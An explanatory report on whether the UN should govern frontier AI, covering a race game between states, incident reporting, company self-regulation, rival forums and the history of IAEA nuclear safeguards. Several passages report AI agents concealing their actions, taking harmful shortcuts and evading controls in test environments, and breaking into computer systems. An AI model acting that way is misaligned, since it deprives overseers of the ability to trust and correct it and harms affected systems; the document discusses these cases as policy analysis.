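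US attorneys general answer to Americans, and none has a duty to warn the Australian government or to consider an Australian loss when deciding whether to settle. An Australian court could hear a claim, but might struggle to get evidence from California. Authorities also can't investigate incidents they haven't heard about. The Panel found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, which is a good argument for a shared reporting system, even for those who oppose a treaty.

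Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is more cautious but reaches a similar conclusion. She told Stokel-Walker that countries should govern AI nationally wherever they can, and that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders. She gave the example of detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. A duty to notify affected countries would also address Albanese's complaint, provided that the duty had a deadline.

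### The race between two states

Some supporters think states need an agreement because none will slow its developers while a rival speeds ahead. A simple game shows when an agreement could help. Suppose states A and B each choose either to restrain their developers, for example by holding back a stronger model until it passes safety tests, or to race. Each cell below uses illustrative numbers to show how good the outcome is, first for A and then for B.

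| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains one point by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B restrains, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain does not solve it, since each state still does better by breaking the promise.

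A penalty can make keeping the agreement the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that the other side detects cheating and *F* the penalty that follows. If its partner complies, a state that cheats has an expected payoff of 4 − *pF*, and a state that keeps the agreement gets 3. Cheating is therefore the worse choice when *pF* is greater than 1. If the penalty is 2, the chance of detection has to be above 50%, and if the penalty is 4, it has to be above 25%. If the penalty is less than 1, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

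The UN could hardly impose such a penalty on a permanent member of the Security Council, which could veto it. The most likely penalty is that the other state starts racing too. If it raced for one later round, both states would get 1 instead of 3 in that round, so the cheat would lose 2, the first penalty in the example. This would not deter a state that expected one secret sprint to give it a permanent lead, because the later round would no longer matter to it. Supporters also have to show that anyone could detect cheating more than half the time, which is a technical question about verification.

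Now suppose that racing alone is itself dangerous, because the winner may lose control of what it builds, and is worth only 2.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, since 3 is more than 2. Neither side gains by cheating, so mutual restraint holds without any penalty once each side trusts the other. But if A expects B to race, A will race too, since 1 is still more than 0. Let *q* be the chance, in A's view, that B will restrain. A can expect 3*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing, so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. Inspections would still be useful, mostly because they could reassure each side that the other is restraining.

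Both governments have to see the danger, however. If one thinks it would do better by racing alone than if both held back, it will race, and the other, knowing this, will race too. A scientific body that both governments trusted could therefore do some good without any power to punish, by persuading the less worried government that a lead is dangerous even for the country that holds it.

Company heads have begun to talk in these terms. Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier" by slowing down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without giving much detail. We can't infer from their support which game they are in, because in both games a developer would like its rivals to slow down.

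The best reply to the race argument is that it supports a deal between the United States and China, but not necessarily one among all 193 UN member states. If these two countries restrained their developers, most of the race would stop. Without them, a treaty signed by every other state would hardly slow it. *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* (Patrick, Singer and Velasco, 2026) names two obstacles to a UN role: the rivalry between these two countries and the competition between private companies. A government could restrain the companies on its own territory by law, without a treaty, but it may be unwilling to if it thinks the other country's companies will benefit. The UN could provide a shared assessment of the danger and perhaps a neutral inspector, but it cannot make the two governments decide to stop.

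### Companies and their own rules

The UN's advisory body wrote in 2024 that AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone", according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). By September 2026, some of the AI companies agreed, at least in public. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that the companies' leaders were saying "in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to them, and that they were right. Citizen Digital's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* quotes the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warning that a handful of men hold "almost unlimited power over AI".

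Their argument is partly about incentives. A developer bears the whole cost of delaying a product, but much of the damage from an accident falls on other people. It will therefore tend to test less than the public would want, even if its managers are careful and sincere, and competition makes this worse.

One argument against a UN framework is that the companies know far more than any UN body about how their models work. Tony Oweke, the former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that the public bodies meant to keep the companies in check lack their expertise. A committee of diplomats could easily require a test that developers have learned to pass without making their models safer. Schüür would even accept industry self-regulation where it is effective. But the companies' expertise is a reason to consult them and to hire people with the same skills, not to let them decide when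 their own tests are good enough. Oweke also said that the companies had asked governments to band together on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it.

The argument establishes that public authorities should set the rules, but those authorities could be American, Chinese or European. Extending the argument to the UN requires the further claim that the home governments will not act, perhaps because of the AI race, or will protect only their own citizens.

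### Countries that bear the risk without a say

Most countries do not build frontier models, but their hospitals, banks and ministries are exposed to them. Guterres warned at the July launch of the Scientific Panel's first report that governments and the public will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing without shared rules (UN News, 2026). When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February, he said the Panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

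Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI development lies with "a handful of AI companies and the few governments that host them". She has the more modest hope that the UN can make sure the rest of the world is not simply subjected to the AI race.

A sceptic could answer that a seat at a conference does not protect anyone, since Barbados could vote for strict tests and developers in California or Hangzhou could still ignore them. Countries may have more power as buyers than as voters, because a group of them that refused to buy untested systems would cost the developers money. Giving each state one vote is also an odd way to represent people who bear a risk, since Barbados would have as much weight as India.

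These are good objections to relying on votes alone, but a common framework could help buyers too. A small government that wants to refuse unsafe models can seldom afford to identify them itself, and shared test results would give it a standard to write into contracts. Whether it also has a right to help write the rules is a moral question. People who think anyone exposed to a serious risk deserves a say will want a universal forum even if it is slower, while those who judge institutions only by results will want to know how much the delay reduces safety.

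### Are the dangers overstated?

A government that thinks the danger from AI is small has little reason to accept the burdens of a treaty. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the American broadcaster CBS in September that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0% and that it was irresponsible to frighten people (Chen, 2026, *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*). He was replying to researchers who had warned that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. One of them, Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

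Members of the UN Panel also objected to this kind of talk when they presented their brief on 21 September. Joelle Barral, a Panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful" and that scientists should work out what they know and do not know. AFP described the remarks as a warning against "apocalyptic" rhetoric (*UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Hürriyet Daily News). Ressa, who spoke at the same event, criticised both extremes, saying that people had long treated AI risk either as the end of everything or as something that "doesn't really matter". Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, which experts still disagree about.

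Barral and Ressa did not say that the dangers were small, and they belong to a body that had just described AI agents concealing their actions. Opponents of a framework can cite them against claims of imminent extinction, but hardly against incident reports or independent tests. Huang, by contrast, does dispute the danger. He has an interest in AI developers not slowing down, because his company sells them chips. Heads of AI companies who warn of catastrophe have an interest too, because a frightening product also sounds powerful, but these interests don't prove either side wrong.

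Other critics accept that the harm was real but think the Panel misdescribed its cause. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that OpenAI's system did what its developers had built it to do. They write that harmful shortcuts become the logical route when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its norms weakly. They also reject an agent's written notes as evidence of intentions, because they see the notes as only plausible text given the training data and the context. They would rely on corporate liability, which does not require anyone to accept a contested story about catastrophe. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that talk of "rogue" agents can thwart investigators by obscuring how the systems work.

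They are right that a company should not escape blame by blaming its software. The Panel partly agrees, since it described words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for behaviour that follows from deliberate corporate choices. But it found that courts would have difficulty deciding what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care and who pays when losses are too large for a single firm. The last problem matters most in the worst cases, because the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter a company that knows it could not pay for a disaster costing more than the company is worth. Liability and rules made in advance could therefore work together.

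Evidence should resolve the rest of the disagreement. If the incidents came from careless security, they should become rare once developers secure their test environments properly. If training produces agents that look for ways around controls, incidents should continue even in well-secured laboratories and perhaps become harder to notice. Outsiders can tell which explanation is right only if companies report what happens.

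### Slow negotiations and weak terms

In September 2025, scientists and other public figures urged governments to establish AI "red lines" by the end of 2026, meaning limits that no system or user may cross (The Star, *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, 2025). Less than a month before that deadline, the UN's members have not adopted any.

Delay matters because AI models could change greatly while a treaty is being negotiated. The Scientific Panel found that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, task length would double eight to fifteen times in a negotiation as long as the cybercrime convention's, which took five years, and two to four times in one as long as the climate convention's, which took 17 months.

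States can move faster when they are frightened and the subject is narrow. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, they adopted a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents. They can also write a treaty so that its technical parts can be updated without a new ratification each time. Under the main convention on safety at sea, many amendments take effect on a fixed date unless enough states object. An AI convention could put its list of tests in an annex that is updated the same way. However, governments would have to trust the body that drew up the list, and a state that objected could usually opt out.

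Negotiating among so many governments can weaken an agreement as well as delay it. If each has a veto, the text can be no stronger than the most reluctant of them will accept. Russia wants any dialogue on AI to work by consensus, and the 2025 resolution, which states adopted by consensus, created a panel that may not prescribe policy. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a more general version of this criticism in 1996, arguing that states comply well with many treaties because the treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway.

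The UN usually seeks consensus but does not require it. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, and the United States later signed the treaty but never ratified it. A vote can get a strong text adopted over a few objections, but it cannot make the objectors join. For frontier AI, the likely objectors include the countries with the most developers, so supporters may have to choose between a weak agreement that includes those countries and a strong one that does not.

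### The influence of authoritarian states

Some critics fear that a UN process would give authoritarian governments influence over a technology that people use to speak, search and organise. Their best example is the cybercrime convention. Russia sponsored the resolution that began the negotiations in 2019, and the General Assembly passed it although the United States and the EU's members opposed it. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the finished treaty because they thought it would help governments obtain people's data across borders without enough protection.

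AI safeguards carry a similar danger. To prevent misuse, a company may monitor what people ask its models and keep records of suspicious requests. A rule meant to stop someone from designing a pathogen could also lead a company to keep records on a journalist, if the rule defined misuse broadly enough. In Geneva, the Group of 77 and China said nothing about human rights, which will not have reassured people with this concern.

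Supporters reply that China already builds frontier AI, so rules that left it out would not cover the second-largest concentration of computing power. Democracies that stay away from a negotiation also lose their chance to change the text. They stayed in the cybercrime treaty talks and obtained some human rights clauses, though critics still thought the clauses inadequate. Britain and the EU signed that treaty in 2025.

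What the rules cover probably matters more than who takes part. A duty to prevent "harmful information" gives governments much more room to censor than a duty to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon. A narrow convention would therefore be safer for human rights as well as easier to negotiate. Some people would still object on principle to making even harmless rules with governments that imprison their critics, and careful drafting will not remove that objection.

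### Immature science and established companies

Rules can also become outdated as the science changes. When the EU's legislators agreed in 2023 to use training compute to identify risky models, most gains in ability came from larger training runs. A year later, developers showed that a model could also solve harder problems by doing more computation while answering, which a training threshold does not count. A parliament can correct such a rule with some effort, but a treaty is harder to change because every party has to agree or at least not object.

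Waiting for the science to mature is also risky, since by then it may be too late to act. The Scientific Panel calls this the "evidence dilemma", according to The Next Web (2026). A sensible compromise is to begin with duties that produce evidence, such as reporting incidents and publishing test results, and leave numerical limits to later protocols. Governments would still have useful records if the science changed.

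Another worry is that large companies might welcome rules because they can afford them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that some big technology companies were using fear of AI to get laws that would burden open-source competitors. If an independent evaluation cost $5 million, it would equal 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion model, but 50% of the cost of a $10 million one. Licensing, which Bengio advocates, could favour established companies more than testing does, because a newcomer might have to wait for permission while its rivals sold their products.

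A capability threshold would reduce the problem by exempting most small developers, but as training becomes cheaper, smaller companies will build models that cross the threshold. Public funding for evaluations would help them, but regulators could not exempt them merely for being small, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it was cheap to train.

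### The UN or a smaller group?

Smaller groups can often agree faster, and their members usually have more in common. Oweke mentioned the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the G7 as other forums where governments could press technology companies. Even Türk, a senior UN official, asked "at a minimum" for agreement among the countries that host AI companies or take part in their supply chains. That group would be much smaller than the UN's membership. It would include the United States, China, Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips but is not a UN member, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them.

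| Forum | Who takes part | US and China both inside? | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 193 states | Yes | Incident notification; a say for every country | Slow, and often works by consensus |
| G20 | Large economies, the EU and the African Union | Yes | Political agreement on common standards | Consensus; no permanent staff |
| G7 and OECD | Mostly rich democracies | US only | Codes of conduct and shared test methods | China does not take part |
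| Coalitions such as the Finnish and Norwegian call | Any willing state | Neither so far | Quick joint positions and pilot projects | No authority over the leading developers |
| US–China talks | Two states | Yes | Restraint in a race | Other countries have no say |

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes activity on three of these scales in September: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's universal processes, where the other efforts might eventually come together. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay would combine these scales by having a few countries set up joint regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials in which their regulators test new products together) and share the results with everyone. Financial regulators already cooperate this way through the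 Global Financial Innovation Network.

A small group can also grow. The world trade system began in 1947 as an agreement among 23 governments, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, now has more than 160 members. But countries that join late have to accept much of what the founders wrote. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and forcing other countries to take sides. China has its own reasons to oppose a Western group, but poorer countries with no stake in China's rivalry with the West may also resent rules they had no part in writing.

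Different tasks therefore suit different forums. A few countries with good laboratories can develop test methods much faster than a UN committee. Restraint in an AI race requires the participation of the states that are racing. Incident notification gains most from wide membership, because an AI agent can break into a system in any country, and a country outside the network might not learn of the danger or be able to warn others.

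### Facts and values

Many of these disputes are about facts, though some depend on future events. Researchers could learn whether agents continue to evade controls in well-secured laboratories, and whether outside evaluators can detect a dangerous capability before release. Governments could run a trial reporting system to learn how many incidents they now miss. The likelihood of a catastrophe is also a factual question, but there has been no catastrophe of this kind from which to estimate it, so well-informed people may disagree about it for a long time.

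Even with better evidence, governments could disagree about which risks to accept. If the United States and Kenya agreed that a new model had one chance in a thousand of causing serious damage abroad, the United States might find the risk acceptable because it would gain jobs, tax revenue and perhaps military strength. Kenya would bear part of the same risk for a much smaller benefit, and could reasonably refuse if it were consulted.

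## How has international control of nuclear technology worked?

Governments took 24 years to build a system for controlling nuclear technology, from the first American proposal in 1946 to the start of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American leaders feared in the early 1960s. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have been good at tracking the material states declare but much less good at finding what states hide. When a state refuses to cooperate, the inspectors depend on the Security Council, which often cannot agree on what to do. The politics around the inspections matter at least as much as the inspections themselves, which are what people who want an "IAEA for AI" usually have in mind.

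### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. The United States was the only country with the bomb. A group of its officials and scientists, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspections alone would not stop countries from making weapons. If every country ran its own nuclear plants, inspectors would have to guess each government's intentions, and a government could use its plants to start making weapons within months. The group therefore proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Any country running such a plant would be breaking the agreement, whatever it said the plant was for.

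Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a version of this plan to the UN in June. He added that violators should always be punished and that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

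The American and Soviet plans disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first, and either order left one side exposed. The Baruch plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union also expected countries friendly to the United States to hold a majority in the new authority. The Gromyko plan would have required the United States to destroy its weapons and then trust a closed country not to build any. Stalin already had a secret bomb programme and might have rejected any version. The UN commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it with its veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

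The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied these years in 2021 for lessons about AI. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens people's existence, but this support can be tenuous and cynical. They also thought secrecy had probably done harm.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower made a more modest proposal for an agency that would receive nuclear material from the countries that had it and supply it to others for electricity, medicine and farming. This gave countries without nuclear technology a reason to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that nobody turned its help to military use. The agency developed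 its system of checks, but hardly developed the fuel bank Eisenhower had imagined.

At first, International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards covered only particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another on condition that the agency inspect it. If the buyer built a second reactor by itself, it did not have to let the agency inspect that one. France tested a bomb in 1960. In 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. China tested a bomb in 1964.

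The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It allowed the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, to keep them. All other parties promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

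The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, counting North Korea, which says it has left. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. France and China, two of the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, joined only in 1992, 22 years after it took effect. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

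More than 180 countries accepted this unequal arrangement because many relied on an American or Soviet promise of protection, and most did not want to pay for a bomb, especially if their neighbours gave up the option too. The treaty is therefore only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Many of the countries without them also complain, with some reason, that the five have not kept their commitments under the treaty.

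Countries that export nuclear technology also restrict its sale. In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They agree on lists of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them. Since 1992, they have generally required buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and have also controlled dual-use technology such as precision machine tools. The guidelines are not binding, and each government issues its own export licences. In 2008, the members made a large exception for India. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded the controls by ordering parts from companies in several countries, and sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

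### How IAEA safeguards work

IAEA safeguards are a continuous process, which begins with a state's own accounts, as NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, explains in a tutorial. In a country without nuclear weapons, the main steps are these:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its nuclear plants.
2. Plant operators measure the material that they receive, produce, ship and lose. A national authority compiles their figures and reports them to the agency.
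3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that nobody can easily move material between visits without leaving a trace.
4. Inspectors visit the plants, compare the books with what they find, count and weigh items, and take samples for laboratories to analyse.
5. The agency's staff evaluate the results together with other information, such as satellite images. The Director General reports problems to the Board of Governors, which consists of 35 member countries.
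6. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it must report this to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Council can then order sanctions, or do nothing.

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024, its inspectors worked at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the agency.

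The accounting in the second and fourth steps resembles a bank's. For each period, inspectors calculate how much material is missing from the books:

**Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 80 kg and ends with 515 kg. It should have 520 kg, so 5 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, allowing for losses in making one. The 5 kg is below that amount, but a second year like the first would bring the total to 10 kg.

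The 5 kg could be missing without any theft, because plutonium sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and no instrument is perfect. If the operator had measured the opening stock 1% too high, that error alone would account for the 5 kg. Inspectors therefore compare the missing amount with the expected measurement error, and investigate when it is too large for error to explain.

This becomes much harder at a big plant. A factory that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel may handle 8,000 kg a year. With a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors also want to avoid false accusations, so a theft has to be even larger for them to detect it reliably. If 80 kg is the standard deviation of the error, and they want a 95% chance of detecting a theft with only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times as large, or more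 than 260 kg.

Inspectors can reduce the problem by drawing up the balance more often. In a monthly balance for the same plant, 1% is about 7 kg, although small errors can still accumulate over the year. Inspectors also rely on seals, cameras and instruments that monitor the process as it runs. Even with 70 years of practice and a metal they can weigh, they can't show through accounting alone that a large plant has lost no material.

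### Iraq's hidden programme

Accounting also fails if a state never declares the material. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared material in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors given much wider powers by the Security Council discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work was done at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

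The agency's members took six years to agree on the main reform, the model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997. It is a separate agreement that each state may conclude with the agency. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit undeclared places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

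By the end of June 2025, 191 states had an IAEA safeguards agreement in force, but 47 of them had no Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. This limits what the agency can conclude. For 2024, it could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use, according to an IAEA summary republished by Energy Jobline (2025). For 31 states without the Additional Protocol, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

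South Africa shows how much easier verification is when a government wants inspectors to succeed. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. In 1993, it admitted this and gave the IAEA access to the sites, records and people it needed to check the government's account.

### North Korea's withdrawal

In North Korea, inspectors found that the country's plutonium declaration was probably false, but diplomacy failed to resolve the dispute. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit the agency's inspectors until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The agency analysed samples and found signs of several operations, so there was probably more plutonium than North Korea had admitted. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993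 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it was due to take effect. The following year it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. The deal lasted until 2002, when American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003. The Board reported it to the Security Council the next month, but the Council did little more than express concern until 2006, the year North Korea tested a bomb in October. The Council then imposed increasingly severe sanctions, but they did not make North Korea give up its weapons. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

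Maintaining "enhanced readiness" to return to North Korea is still one of the agency's tasks in the IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025*.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran remains in the treaty, but inspectors cannot see its most important nuclear sites. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. A 2015 agreement with six world powers gave inspectors unusually wide access, but the agreement broke down after the United States left in 2018. In June 2025, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations. On 12 June, the Board found that Iran had not complied with its obligations.

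Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning and the United States later joined in. Seventeen months later, the agency said it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

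After the attacks, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The two agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, and Iran then let inspectors into most of its undamaged facilities but not the bombed ones, according to the IAEA (2025). The Security Council's six earlier resolutions on Iran came back into force that month under the 2015 agreement, although Russia and China dispute this. A new war with the United States began in February 2026.

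The IAEA Board put off reporting Iran for 15 months. In a joint statement in September 2026, Britain, France, Germany and the United States described repeated postponements, each meant to give Iran time to change course (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). By then, Iran had blocked all field inspections since the previous quarterly report. On 9 September, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council and the General Assembly (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026).

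The referral has not restored access. The only inspections in the latest quarter took place at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks, it had about 440 kg enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs by the agency's estimate if enriched further. The agency cannot confirm that this material is still there or show that Iran has diverted it.

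Iran says it suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors because of the attacks. In a November statement to IAEA members, it argued that it had no guarantee that the United States, which sits on the agency's Board, would not use information from inspections to choose targets for further strikes. Western governments reply that Iran can't suspend a legal duty, and that its failures began years before the bombing. The failures did come first, but Iran's fear is not absurd after two wars. That fear also threatens inspections elsewhere, since a state at risk of attack may conclude that opening its plants makes it less safe.

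Iran could still leave the NPT. In November, the head of its parliament's national security committee said that parliament was ready to pass a withdrawal law as soon as the leadership decided to leave, according to Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026).

### A treaty under strain

The parties meet about every five years to review the NPT. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence about Iran never seeking nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

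The treaty's obligations do not lapse when a conference fails, and most delegations reaffirmed their support for them. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue also caused the 2015 and 2022 conferences to fail, and argues that such meetings should not focus on regional disputes even if they can't ignore them. There were also problems other than Iran. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which are all three parts of the treaty's bargain.

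The agency is also short of money. It has 181 member states and about 2,500 staff (CNN, *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*). Its regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification (IAEA, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Members refused to raise the budget in line with inflation, though the agency now monitors more nuclear material than ever. The draft budget for 2027 keeps the freeze, which the G-77 (2026) described as another reduction of 3.8%. Many members also pay late. The EU complained that €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, was still outstanding.

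### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They meant an international authority that could inspect and audit any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Guterres welcomed the idea the next month. In 2024, his advisory body did not recommend such an agency but left the possibility open in case the risks became more serious. Singapore's foreign minister has since named the IAEA as one of his two models.

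Many specialists in nuclear policy doubt that the nuclear model would suit AI. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House argued in June 2023 that it would not work, and Ian Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Washington, raised similar doubts the same month. A central difficulty is that the nuclear system depends on physical material. Plutonium is scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh, whereas software can be copied. The balance formula would not reveal that a thief had copied a model, because the developer's closing stock would be the same as before.

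Supporters reply that chips are the scarce material in AI. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised processors, and few companies can make them. In 2023, Mauricio Baker compared nuclear verification with possible AI treaties and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large-scale AI development need not be harder than problems that nuclear arms control had managed. Governments would first have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets.

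This is a good answer for training new models, but not for existing ones, since someone with a stolen copy needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. A threshold based on computing power would also go out of date, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb will still be about eight kilograms in 2050.

In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued that a technology is harder to control when outsiders cannot easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and when it is deeply built into a country's armed forces and economy. AI has both problems. Inspectors would need so much access to detect a violation that a state would fear giving away its secrets. Enriched uranium is easier to control because a laboratory can measure its enrichment, and a country has few civilian reasons to enrich it close to weapons grade.

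Private ownership complicates international inspection but need not prevent it. Governments ran most nuclear programmes in 1957, whereas companies build frontier AI. But the IAEA has long inspected privately owned plants in countries such as Japan. This works because the state accepts the duty to allow inspections and makes its companies comply, as it would have to under an AI treaty.

IAEA safeguards are mainly a check on countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept them only under voluntary agreements, at facilities they choose to offer. The five include the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers work. An AI agency would therefore have to inspect states that have never accepted full nuclear safeguards. A closer precedent may be the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch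 outside each other's missile factories. No international agency was involved, and the treaty lasted until 2019.

Governments also agreed on what a nuclear weapon could do. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed more than 100,000 people before the UN discussed the subject. AI agents have broken into computer systems, but the most serious dangers are still forecasts, and governments disagree about how likely they are. Sceptics conclude that states will not accept intrusive inspections based on forecasts. The history only partly supports them, because in 1946 governments knew what the bomb could do and still did not reach an agreement. Washington and Moscow cooperated on the NPT only after both had large arsenals and had come close to war over Cuba in 1962.

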